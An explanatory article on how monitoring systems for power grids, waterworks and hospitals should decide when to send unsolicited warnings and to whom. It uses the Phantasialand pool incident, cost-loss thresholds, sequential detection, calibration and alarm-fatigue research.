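# When AI monitoring of power, water and health services should raise unsolicited warnings, and to whom

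## What is an unsolicited warning, and what must happen for it to prevent harm?

An unsolicited warning is a message about a present or expected danger that monitoring software sends without being asked. Some of the software that monitors power grids, water works and hospital patients around the clock sends such warnings. A warning can give people more time to act, but it also takes their attention and may be wrong. Whoever installs the software must decide how likely a danger has to be to trigger a warning, and who should receive it. Much of what engineers and clinicians know about these questions comes from conventional alarms, which are far older than AI.

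On 13 November 2026, a fault in the automatic dosing equipment at Hotel Ling Bao, part of the Phantasialand theme park near Cologne, Germany, put far too much chlorine into the swimming pool. As Sharma (2026) recounts in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault into a…*, the pool's safety system detected the problem and emailed a warning. Microsoft's email services had failed worldwide the day before, and the message never reached the staff. They learned that something was wrong when guests began to have trouble breathing. About forty emergency responders came to the hotel. Fifteen guests needed triage, most of them for irritated airways, and four went to hospital.

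No account reports that AI played any part. Microsoft described the outage as unrelated to "cyber or AI / agents", and its service did not control the dosing, as Wilkins (2026) points out in *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*. In *15 Verletzte nach Microsoft-Störung im Phantasialand*, Marschner (2026) describes equipment that reported when chlorine left its normal range, so the monitoring seems to have used a fixed limit.

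Marschner adds that nobody noticed because the equipment reported them only by email. Howard (2026) is more cautious, noting in the systems-engineering essay *Chlorine Does Not Wait for Outlook* that the reporting does not establish whether the hotel also had local alarms or automatic protection, or why any such safeguards failed. All of these accounts rely on the regional broadcaster WDR and what the park told it, so the case is better evidence of how a warning can fail than of how this pool was equipped.

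### From detection to protection

The sensor and software at the pool apparently worked, but a warning needs more than that to protect anyone. According to Howard, equipment must detect the condition, and a message must reach the right mailbox, screen or pager. A person must then notice it, understand it and decide what to do. Finally, someone must remove the danger or move people away from it, using equipment that works. If an employee reads about excess chlorine but cannot stop the pump or clear the pool, the warning does not prevent harm.

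Each link depends on the ones before it, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each link. If each of six links (detection, delivery, notice, understanding, decision, action) succeeds 95 per cent of the time once the previous one has, the whole chain succeeds 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a warning system can be mediocre even when its detector is very good. Howard likewise argues that testing each component in isolation cannot establish that people will be protected. He cites Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, which counts every element that a safety function needs, including supporting utilities, as part of the safety system. On that view, the safety analysis of the hotel's pool should have included the hotel's email service.

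The chain also has a deadline. Howard writes it as a simple condition:

t(detect) + t(communicate) + t(respond) + t(protect) < T(harm)

The first term is the time the equipment needs to detect the developing problem, and the second is the time the message takes to reach someone. The response time covers noticing, understanding and deciding. The protection time lasts until the chosen action takes effect, which can be well after somebody turns a valve. The right side is the time from the original fault to harmful exposure. It depends on the chemistry and the bathers' habits, not on how long the email provider takes to restore service.

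Suppose that a dosing fault makes a pool harmful after 40 minutes, the sensor takes 5 minutes to register it, a message takes 1 minute to arrive, and stopping the pump and clearing the water takes 10. People then have 24 minutes to notice the message, understand it and decide what to do. If the attendant checks messages every half hour, the system will sometimes fail even when every component is working. A more sensitive limit might detect the fault after 2 minutes instead of 5, which would give people 3 more minutes but usually cause more false alarms. At Phantasialand, the delay in delivery was enough by itself to make the warning too late. Microsoft announced on Saturday 14 November that it had restored service to the remaining customers, and an email that arrived then would have been accurate but of no use to Friday's guests.

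Stadt Kevelaer's *Alarm at the outdoor pool on Monday morning* describes an incident at a public pool, also in western Germany. An alarm in the pool's technical room, which also uses a fixed limit, sounds automatically when the chlorine concentration is too high. A leaking valve set it off. The pool was cleared, police and firefighters arrived, and a specialist company replaced the valve and checked the others. By contrast, the Phantasialand message led to no action, although this is not a controlled comparison, because Kevelaer had a small amount of gas in the technical room and Phantasialand had overdosed water with people in it.

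### Warnings, alarms and automatic protection

The process industries use a narrower term, "alarm", for some of these messages. The American standard ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation first issued in 2009, and its international counterpart IEC 62682 define the term. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) reproduces the definition of an alarm as an audible or visible means of indicating to the operator a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response".

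*Alarm Management*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, explains what each part of that definition excludes. There must be an indication, so a limit that only writes to a log or triggers a control action is not an alarm. The indication must go to the operator, so information for an engineer or a manager does not qualify. It must concern a problem, so a pump that has stopped as planned does not qualify either. It must also require a defined response that the operator needs to make promptly, and a condition that needs no prompt response should not have an alarm.

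"Unsolicited warning" is a broader term than "alarm". It includes control-room alarms, but also an email telling a maintenance engineer that a transformer will probably fail next month, or a message to a health authority. It also covers dangers that have not yet produced any abnormal condition. For example, a model may estimate that a patient will deteriorate tonight while every reading on the monitor is still acceptable. Whether a hospital should handle that message as an alarm depends largely on whether anyone can name the prompt response it requires.

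An unsolicited warning reaches people who have not asked for it, so it may interrupt more important work. A doctor who asks a program for a patient's risk score, by contrast, has already chosen to attend to that patient. People may also come to rely on unsolicited warnings, and so take their absence as a sign of safety.

A display is also not a warning if it works only when somebody looks at it. When a chlorine reading turns red on a screen in an empty office, only the detection step and perhaps the delivery step are complete. An operator watching the screen may catch the fault sooner than any message would have reached them, but the protection then depends on someone watching.

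An automatic shutdown does not need a person to act. A controller that stops the dosing pump at a set concentration needs no mailbox or attendant, and the response time in Howard's condition is almost zero. Designers generally prefer such protection where it is feasible. *A.1 General guidance*, an annex to the medical alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8, ranks inherently safe design first among ways to control a risk, followed by protective measures in the equipment and then information such as warnings and instructions. It places alarm systems in both of the last two categories because they are built into the equipment but work by informing a person.

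Automatic action can also cause harm. Disconnecting a power line can overload neighbouring lines, and stopping an infusion pump can deprive a patient of a drug. Warnings matter most where the right action depends on judgement, or where no machine can carry it out. Warnings and automatic action can also share equipment. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the current edition of IEC 62682, covers the alarms that automatic safety systems present to operators but leaves the design of those systems to other standards.

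The same document defines "acknowledge" as an operator action that confirms recognition of an alarm. An acknowledgement therefore shows that somebody has seen the warning, but not whether they understood it or acted on it.

The possible recipients of a warning differ by sector. On a power grid, they include the control-room operator, the shift supervisor, neighbouring grid operators, field crews, the energy regulator and customers. At a waterworks, a warning may go to the plant operator, an on-call engineer, the laboratory, the health authority or households, which may receive a boil water notice. In a hospital, it may go to the bedside nurse, the treating doctor, an emergency team that serves several wards, or the patient.

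### Four kinds of monitoring system

The oldest kind is the fixed limit, which compares a measurement with a number that an engineer or clinician chose. IEC 62682 calls the result an absolute alarm and gives the levels "high-high, high, low, low-low" as examples. Anyone can inspect the rule and see why the alarm sounded. However, a fixed limit does not account for context. A heart rate that is alarming in a sleeping patient may be ordinary in one who has just climbed the stairs. Some systems therefore change the limit. OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, which maps IEC 62682's terms onto a common format for industrial data, lists an adaptive alarm, whose limit an algorithm changes.

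An anomaly detector is a statistical model of normal behaviour. It learns from past data how readings usually vary together, and warns when new readings depart far enough from that pattern. It can detect faults that nobody thought to list in advance. But unusual readings are not always dangerous, and a public holiday may move them as far from the usual pattern as a burst main does.

Predictive models are statistical too, but they estimate the probability of a specific event within a set period, such as a cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. Developers fit them to past cases whose outcomes are known. The software sends a warning when the estimate passes the warning threshold, which is an explicit number that someone can raise or lower.

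A language-model agent is software that is built around a large language model (a system trained on text) and can also use other programs. It can read maintenance notes, nursing records and sensor logs together, then write a message and perhaps choose who receives it. Its warning threshold may come from written instructions and the model's training rather than a set number, which makes it harder to adjust and audit. An agent can also be added to an older system, such as a fixed-limit alarm. If it filters the alarm's output before the operator sees it, it adds another point where the warning can fail.

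### Measuring right and wrong warnings

The same four outcomes are possible for every kind of system. If a danger is real, the system either warns correctly or misses the event. If there is no danger, it either raises a false alarm or correctly stays silent. Sensitivity is the share of real events for which the system warns, and positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct.

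People often confuse these two measures, but they can differ greatly. The difference depends mostly on the base rate, which is how often the dangerous event occurs among the cases watched. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector applied to two groups of 10,000 cases. The detector warns in 80 per cent of real events and 5 per cent of safe cases.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
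| Real events | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct warnings | 80 | 800 |
| Missed events | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms | 495 | 450 |
| Correct silences | 9,405 | 8,550 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 64% |

Both columns describe the same detector. Nearly two in three of its warnings are right when the event is common, but six out of seven are wrong when it is rare, because the small error rate then applies to many more safe cases. With sensitivity s, base rate b and a false-alarm rate f among safe cases, the positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are right) is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). For this detector, it drops below 2 per cent at one event per thousand cases. Serious failures of grids and water supplies are rarer than that on most days, so a control room can learn little from a supplier's sensitivity figure alone about how often its staff will face false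 alarms.

These counts depend on whether a "case" is a patient, a patient's day or a single hourly reading, and the same software will have a different base rate under each definition. If a nurse responds to a correct warning and prevents the patient from deteriorating, a simple comparison of warnings with outcomes will count that warning as a false alarm.

The counts also don't measure whether a warning came in time. Lead time does, and the term has two meanings. It can mean the time between the warning and the event, which has to be long enough for the message to arrive and for people to respond and complete the protective action. It can also mean the time between the warning and when people would have noticed the problem anyway. If a warning comes six hours before a patient collapses, but the nurse has already called the doctor, the lead time is six hours in the first sense and zero in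 the second.

A measure of the detector's performance would count Phantasialand as a correct warning, because the danger was real and the system sent its message, even though the rest of the chain failed. Lowering the warning threshold would not have helped those guests. When the rest of the chain works, a lower threshold catches more real events, and catches them earlier, but it also produces more false alarms. Each false alarm takes up attention and, over time, adds to alert fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or weakly because they have seen too many useless warnings.

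## How likely must the danger be before a warning is worth sending?

A warning threshold can come from comparing two costs. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, such as a technician's wasted trip. Let L be the net loss that people avoid when they respond to a true warning, after subtracting the cost of the response. If the probability of danger is p, a warning saves pL on average and wastes (1 − p)C. It is worth sending when the saving is larger than the waste:

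pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a false call-out costs a waterworks €2,000, and a timely response to real contamination avoids a net loss of €400,000. A warning is then worth sending if the probability of contamination is above 2,000 / 402,000, or about 0.5 per cent. The waterworks would break even with 200 false alarms for every true one.

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule and usually write the threshold as C/L. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, derive it from the fable. Villagers who respond to the boy's cry lose time worth C whether or not there is a wolf, and they lose sheep worth L if they stay at home and the wolf is real. An hour of six villagers' time is worth about $60 and three sheep $600, so the boy should shout when the probability of a wolf reaches 10 per cent. L is the whole loss, which equals C plus the net loss, so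 C/L gives the same threshold as C/(C + net loss). *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the rule to computer-security alerts. It assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1 per cent.

L is zero if staff already know about the danger or can no longer do anything about it, and then no probability is high enough to justify a warning. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) point out that even an accurate prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may be of little use if it arrives after doctors have begun treatment.

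### Rare events

A threshold of 0.5 per cent is often hard to meet when the danger is rare. Suppose that software judges a water sensor's readings every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and wrongly warns on 0.1 per cent of safe readings. It produces about 105 false alarms a year. If real events happen once every five years and the software catches 90 per cent of such events, it sends an average of 0.18 true warnings a year. About 0.17 per cent of its alarms are then right, roughly a third of the threshold.

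The false alarms cost about €210,000 a year and the true warnings save €72,000, so responding to the sensor's warnings loses money. It would break even at about 36 false alarms a year, or one in roughly 2,900 readings, but this software makes one in 1,000. Judging the readings every minute at the same error rate would produce five times as many false alarms.

Computer security has a similar problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation, where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

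Changing a program's settings does not easily solve this. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the developers of five water-monitoring programs real utility data with simulated contamination added. *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (EPA, 2013) found that settings that reduced invalid alerts generally reduced detection too. No program was best overall, and results depended heavily on how much the water normally varied at each location.

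The number of alarms also depends on how often the software repeats itself. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) compares an AI agent for intensive care with fixed threshold rules that stay silent for a set time after each alert. Lengthening that silence from 2 hours to 12, the longest interval tried, raised the rules' average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 10.5 to 34.3 per cent. However, F1 does not measure the consequences of missed or false alarms, and a patient may get worse again during the silence.

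### Why one alarm can differ from the average

The 0.17 per cent is an average over all the sensor's alarms, but the rule applies to each alarm. Suppose 95 of the 105 false alarms come from small deviations, which account for only 0.03 of the 0.18 true warnings. Large deviations produce the other 10 false alarms and the other 0.15 true warnings. About 1.5 per cent of the large-deviation alarms would then be right, which is three times the threshold. Responding to them would save €60,000 a year and cost €20,000, while responding to the small-deviation alarms would save €12,000 and cost €190,000. The waterworks should then keep the sensor but stop sending technicians out for small deviations.

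By the same reasoning, a threshold of 10 per cent makes fewer than 90 per cent of warnings false, because only the weakest warnings have a probability near 10 per cent. Roulston and Smith show that if a reliable forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of false warnings is (1 − threshold) / 2, or 45 per cent here. Real alerts also vary in strength. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), which uses past hospital records, the share of true alerts rises from 25 per cent among weaker alerts to 66 per cent among stronger ones.

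### Waiting for more evidence

More readings can make it clearer whether a danger is real, but waiting for them leaves less time to respond. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) included this trade-off in an early general model of warning systems. The statistical theory of this trade-off is called sequential detection, and its best-known method is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page proposed in the 1950s.

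Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain the procedure. An engineer first describes how readings vary in normal operation (f₀) and how they would vary after a fault (f₁). For each new reading x, the software calculates how many times more probable x is under the fault pattern than under the normal one, and takes the logarithm. The result is positive if the reading looks more like a fault and negative if it looks more normal. The software adds it to a running total W, which it never lets fall below zero:

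W(new) = max(0, W(old) + log[f₁(x) / f₀(x)])

The monitor warns when the running total W reaches a set level. In normal operation W keeps dropping back to zero. After a fault it tends to climb, even if no single reading looks alarming.

The engineer sets the level by choosing an acceptable average time between false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the average delay in detecting a fault is roughly the natural logarithm of that time, counted in readings, divided by the average information in each reading. For normally distributed readings whose average shifts by k standard deviations (a standard deviation measures their usual spread), the information is k²/2. With a reading every five minutes, this gives the following delays:

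| Average time between false alarms | Delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay, shift of 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|
| About 5 weeks | 1.5 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 1 year | 1.9 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 10 years | 2.3 hours | 9.2 hours |

Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so cutting false alarms from one a year to one in ten years adds only 23 minutes for the larger shift. Small shifts take far longer to detect at any setting.

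A fixed limit applied to one reading at a time does worse on shifts of this size. If it triggers a warning on 0.1 per cent of safe readings, it gives a false alarm every three or four days, yet takes about four and a half hours on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It does well when a fault is large and sudden, because the first bad reading is enough to trigger a warning.

CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms, but only if readings vary independently and the engineer has described both patterns correctly. Water quality often drifts for hours when pumps start or a reservoir refills, so the real figures will be worse. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field, points out that no method is fastest for every moment at which the fault might begin. If false alarms come a year apart on average, the chance of at least one within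 a given year is about 63 per cent, because they arrive more or less at random.

The deadline limits how long the software can wait. If people have 24 minutes to notice a message and decide what to do, as in the illustrative pool, none of the delays in the table is short enough. The designer must then accept more false alarms, buy a sensor that gives more information per reading, or install automatic protection.

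Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, put the costs and the value of waiting into one calculation. After each batch of readings, their statistical model updates the probability of failure and simulates possible futures to recalculate the threshold that gives the lowest expected cost, counting both unnecessary closures and collapses. Keeping the bridge open is risky, but it lets the manager decide again later with more data.

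For a Swedish steel bridge with a cracked member, the warning thresholds at two sensors near the crack were about 0.06 per cent. The predicted risk for up to a month ahead was still below that, so the model would not yet have sent a warning. This retrospective demonstration used five later sets of readings that a manager would not have had at the time.

### Calibration and confirmation

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, but many systems produce only a score. Kamran and colleagues report that at the University of Michigan's hospital, the Epic sepsis model (a statistical model) triggers an alert at a score of six on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of six need not mean a 6 per cent chance of sepsis. A hospital committee chose that threshold from the vendor's recommended range of five to eight.

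A model is calibrated if, for example, about 2 per cent of the cases it rates at 2 per cent turn out to be real, and likewise for its other probabilities. Developers can calibrate a model by fitting a curve that converts its scores into observed frequencies. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* does this before comparing thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent. Without calibration, the right formula can still lead to bad decisions. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 per cent when the true figure is 0.05 per cent, the waterworks will answer alarms that cost ten times what they save.

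Rare events make calibration hard to check. If 0.5 per cent of alarms were real, a waterworks would need about 2,000 alarms to see ten real events, and even ten would give only a rough estimate of the rate. At 36 alarms a year, that would take more than fifty years. Simulations can estimate a detector's sensitivity, but not how often contamination happens. For a trial in Cincinnati, described in EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014), researchers simulated 2,015 contaminations of the water network. A detectable concentration reached a monitoring station in 737 of them, and CANARY, a statistical anomaly detector, warned in 87 per cent of those.

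A second signal can raise the probability that a warning is right much more than a better model can. Suppose the waterworks installs another sensor with the same error rates and sends a technician only when both sensors warn about the same reading. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 105 a year to about one in ten years, while true warnings fall only from 0.18 to 0.16 a year. About 61 per cent of alarms are then right.

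The two sensors' false alarms may not be independent, because a power fault or a burst of air in the pipe may disturb both sensors at once. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also affects the second, about 10 or 11 false alarms remain each year, and only 1.5 per cent of alarms are correct. That is still three times the threshold. But confirmation can take time, particularly if the second signal is a laboratory test.

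*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) examines how the right way to combine two reports depends on how they are related. It judges methods of combining probabilities by the losses from the resulting decisions. A wrong combined probability adds to those losses only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the right one. A waterworks with a threshold of 0.5 per cent therefore doesn't need to know whether the probability is 20 or 60 per cent, but it does need to know whether it is 0.2 or 0.8 per cent.

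### Graded warnings

People can respond to a warning in several ways, and each has its own cost and therefore its own threshold. If an operator can check a water alarm from the control room for €50, the threshold for requesting that check is about 0.012 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. The sensor with 105 false alarms a year, which did not justify the cost of its call-outs, would then cost about €5,000 in checks and could still save up to €72,000, provided that the check reliably identifies the real events.

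The Cincinnati trial worked much like this. Routine checks took a median of 4.5 minutes. In the first drill, an operator noticed the alert after two minutes and called a chemist, who judged it valid at 25 minutes. The chemist told the emergency response manager, staff began to collect a water sample remotely, and a technician then inspected the station. After just over two hours, the manager concluded that contamination was possible. Each step required more effort than the one before, and staff took it only because the earlier steps had made contamination seem more likely.

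Over the two-and-a-half-year evaluation, reviewers identified 49 real incidents of unusual water quality. CANARY detected 69 per cent of them, and these detections made up 5 per cent of its alerts. Monthly alerts fell from 154 to 19 as the sensors and software improved, and the utility considered about 15 a month sustainable. None of the incidents was contamination, however, so 5 per cent is not the right probability to use when L is €400,000. The trial is better evidence that a utility can tolerate a high share of false alarms when alerts are cheap to check.

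The software can also use a lower threshold to decide when to collect more data before it interrupts anyone. In a method described by Veeravalli and Banerjee, the software skips readings below the lower of two thresholds to save effort, takes every reading between the two, and warns above the upper one. In their examples, this method can skip more than half of the readings before a fault while adding at most 10 per cent to the detection delay.

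Grades also help people decide what to look at first. According to *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), reviewers who faced tens of thousands of alarms had no standard way to rank them, so they treated strong and weak alarms alike and missed important events. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) suggests showing a continuous risk score for every patient and interrupting staff only for those at highest risk. There should be no more grades than there are different responses, because if staff do the same thing for "amber" and "red", the distinction only gives them more to read.

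### When people disagree about the costs

The rule requires judgment because someone has to supply C and L, and the threshold depends on the value they assign to a life. Li and colleagues count each death as €1.67 million and show that the threshold falls as the costs of reconstruction and deaths grow relative to the costs of disrupted traffic.

Warnings and missed events also burden different people. A waterworks pays for call-outs, while households bear most of the harm from contaminated water. If the waterworks would lose €40,000 of the €400,000 and counts only its own losses, its threshold rises from 0.5 to 4.8 per cent. Households would want a warning at about a tenth of that probability. In a hospital, warnings interrupt nurses, but it is patients who are harmed when an event is missed.

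One answer is to publish the probability and let everyone apply their own threshold. As *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains, when the forecast chance of rain is 10 per cent, only users whose cost-loss ratio is below 10 per cent should act. Roulston and Smith favour this approach because it separates forecasting from deciding. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, note that people in earlier studies made better decisions when they received probabilities, though not the best possible ones. This only partly solves the problem for unsolicited warnings, because someone must still decide at what probability to interrupt people.

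Decision-curve analysis, which medical researchers use widely, offers another way to handle the disagreement. It compares systems over a range of thresholds instead of assuming one ratio of costs. Choosing a threshold t implies a view about costs: under the basic rule, C/L equals t / (1 − t). A threshold of 5 per cent means that a missed event matters 19 times as much as a false alarm, and a threshold of 30 per cent means that it matters about 2.3 times as much, as *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* points out. For n cases, the analysis calculates

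net benefit = true warnings / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

This measure counts benefit in true warnings, minus a deduction for false alarms, and nobody has to put a price on either. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to Peirce, who defined the benefit of a prediction method from the profit of each correct decision and the loss from each false one. It adds that in medicine these amounts are usually impossible to measure.

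Analysts compare the result with two simple policies, always warning and never warning. The table shows net benefit per 10,000 cases for the earlier hypothetical detector, which gives 80 true warnings and 495 false alarms at a base rate of 1 per cent. Never warning always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | Use the detector | Always warn |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 75.0 | 0.0 |
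| 5% | 53.9 | −421 |
| 10% | 25.0 | −1,000 |
| 20% | −43.8 | −2,375 |

The detector is better than both simple policies for any threshold between about 0.2 and 14 per cent. A manager who wants a threshold of 10 per cent and a patients' group that wants 1 per cent can therefore agree to use it, even though they disagree about how much a missed event matters compared with a false alarm. If a missed event matters a thousand times as much, treating every case as dangerous is better than using the detector.

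A similar method has been useful outside medicine. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) calculates the value of its icing forecasts for many cost-loss ratios and does not recommend a single threshold. But a decision curve does not show which threshold to use. It scores early and late warnings the same, and analysts can make a poor system look good by choosing the range of thresholds after seeing the results.

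### Extreme losses and people who stop listening

The rule also works poorly for very large losses. If contamination could cause a loss of €400 million, the threshold drops to about 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000. No waterworks can estimate probabilities that finely, and almost any odd reading would justify a call-out. The rule also treats a one-in-200,000 chance of losing €400 million as equivalent to a certain loss of €2,000, but many people would pay more than €2,000 to avoid that risk of disaster.

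Instead of measuring losses in money, analysts can use a measure of "disutility" that gives extra weight to extreme losses. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) does this in a model of military warnings, using the decision-maker's attitude to risk rather than that of the analyst who sends the warning. By the same logic, a hospital or utility, rather than its software supplier, should choose how much extra weight disasters receive. The paper also shows why the calculation must include the cost of small alerts. If alerts below a certain cost were treated as free, the analyst would have a reason to immediately send one for the worst crisis whose alert fell below that threshold.

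A higher weight on disasters lowers the threshold further, so it doesn't reduce the large number of call-outs. Simple first checks and second signals help more, because they change the probability or the consequences of a mistake. An operator can also limit the number of warnings directly by setting an attention budget.

The basic rule also leaves out alert fatigue, which should be counted in C, the cost of a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance of a response to the next real warning by one percentage point. In the waterworks example, this adds €4,000 (1 per cent of €400,000) to C. That raises C from €2,000 to €6,000 and the threshold from 0.5 to about 1.5 per cent.

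Roulston and Smith studied this effect with a model in which fewer people comply as the threshold falls. When the cost-loss ratio is 1 per cent, the ordinary rule sets the threshold at 1 per cent. But if users are moderately intolerant of false alarms and forecasts often reach high probabilities, the best threshold is about 30 per cent. In the model, raising the threshold to that level increases compliance from about 40 per cent of users to 79 per cent and cuts the expected cost by more than half.

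The correction matters much less when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms. Raising the threshold then saves under 5 per cent, because users ignore nearly all warnings that are not near-certain, and the forecaster can seldom give near-certain ones. Serious failures of water and power supplies probably resemble this case more closely. Roulston and Smith assumed the relationship between threshold and compliance rather than measuring it, and they describe the real relationship as poorly understood. It may also depend on what happens after a false alarm. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that a single false alarm usually does not reduce the public's response to the next warning if people understand why it happened.

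## What do false alarms cost, and when do people stop responding?

A waterworks can see from its invoices what a false call-out costs, but it is harder to measure how much false alarms reduce people's attention to later warnings. The earlier example relied on an assumption that each false alarm makes people one percentage point less likely to respond to the next real warning. Replacing that assumption requires evidence about how people behave after many useless warnings.

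The direct harm from a false alarm comes from what people do about it. A technician drives to a healthy pump, a laboratory tests clean water, a patient takes antibiotics for an infection that isn't there, or an operator shuts down a plant that was running well. In intensive care, much of the harm is lost staff time. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a study of a questionnaire on alarm fatigue, cites an estimate that staff spend nearly a third of their working hours on false alarms.

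When false alarms wear down people's attention and trust, the harm comes only later, when somebody ignores a warning about a real danger or responds too slowly. This harm can grow even as spending on call-outs falls. If staff stop going out to a sensor they distrust, its call-out bill drops to zero, and a manager who looks only at the bill will think the sensor has improved.

### Compliance and reliance

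*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) describes two ways people depend on a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system warns, as when a nurse goes to the bedside because a monitor sounds. Reliance is holding back while the system is silent, as when a nurse stays with another patient because the monitor is quiet.

Compliance with warnings should depend on the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are right. Reliance on the detector when it is silent should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are right. For the hypothetical detector with a base rate of 1 per cent, the positive value is 14 per cent and the negative value is 99.8 per cent. More false alarms would lower the positive value and barely change the negative one, while more missed events would mainly lower the negative value.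 People who learn from experience should therefore respond to fewer warnings after many false alarms, and check the readings themselves more often after missed events.

When events are rare, it is hard to learn from experience whether a detector's silence can be trusted. If events occur in 1 per cent of cases, a broken detector that never warns is still right 99 per cent of the time, so staff could rely on it for a long time before anything went wrong.

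The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms reduce only compliance (responding to alarms) or also reliance (trusting the system when it is silent). Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, name four studies that support a separate effect on compliance and three in which false alarms damaged reliance as well. An experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer also suggests that false alarms damage both. When the risk was high, people with a system prone to misses often re-checked the situation after a silence, while people with a system prone to false alarms re-checked more after alarms and after silences too. The false alarms seem to have made the second group doubt the whole system.

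### Experiments on crying wolf

In his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described his laboratory research on the cry-wolf effect. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later announced another. Their physical signs of fear were weaker the second time. This shows that a cancelled threat makes the next one less frightening, but people who feel less fear may still act on a warning.

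Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people responded to alarms when 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them were true. About 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to that share, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10 per cent answered all of them or none. Manzey and colleagues summarise another 1995 experiment, by Getty and colleagues, in which people responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true and shifted clearly to slow responses when 25 per cent were.

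Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent are true, answering all of them is right 75 per cent of the time, while answering a random 75 per cent is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Under the cost-loss rule, too, that person should answer all such alarms or none.

Matching the response rate to the share of warnings that are right also changes which detector is best. The table compares the earlier detector with a stricter one when staff respond this way, over 10,000 cases that include 100 real events.

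| | Earlier detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate among safe cases | 5% | 0.5% |
| Correct warnings | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms | 495 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 55% |
| Real events that staff answer | 11 | 33 |

The stricter detector misses twice as many events, yet staff answer three times as many of the real ones.

People in these experiments often had no way to check an alarm, and being able to check strongly affects whether people respond. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who did several tasks at once, one of them with the help of an alarm system. Depending on the group, between 10 and 90 per cent of alarms were true. When participants could not check the alarms, most left many unanswered if half or fewer were true. When they could compare an alarm with the underlying data, this happened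 much less, even though checking took time from another task. Making the check more laborious did not change that result, but adding another task did. A "check first" policy is therefore likely to work in a control room on a quiet day but may be unreliable during an emergency.

### When an aid is worse than none

*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 20 studies of people working with unreliable automated aids. People performed worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 0.70. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold nearer 0.75 and explains that performance suffers because people may keep depending on a poor aid when they would do better to ignore it.

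The 0.70 figure is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct in experiments where dangerous events are usually common, so it does not apply to real alarms. The waterworks sensor classifies 99.9 per cent of its readings correctly, far above 0.70, but only 0.17 per cent of its alarms are correct.

Newer studies with AI aids also find that people rely on them too much. In the face-matching experiments of *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), performance fell steeply whenever the AI gave a wrong answer. Participants faced no consequences for mistakes, which may have made them more willing to agree with the AI. By contrast, in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), a survey about software that looks for bleeding in the brain, many radiologists saw false positives as a major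 practical barrier. The paper links this to an "accuracy paradox", in which a tool with acceptable test results seems poor to its users when the condition is rare.

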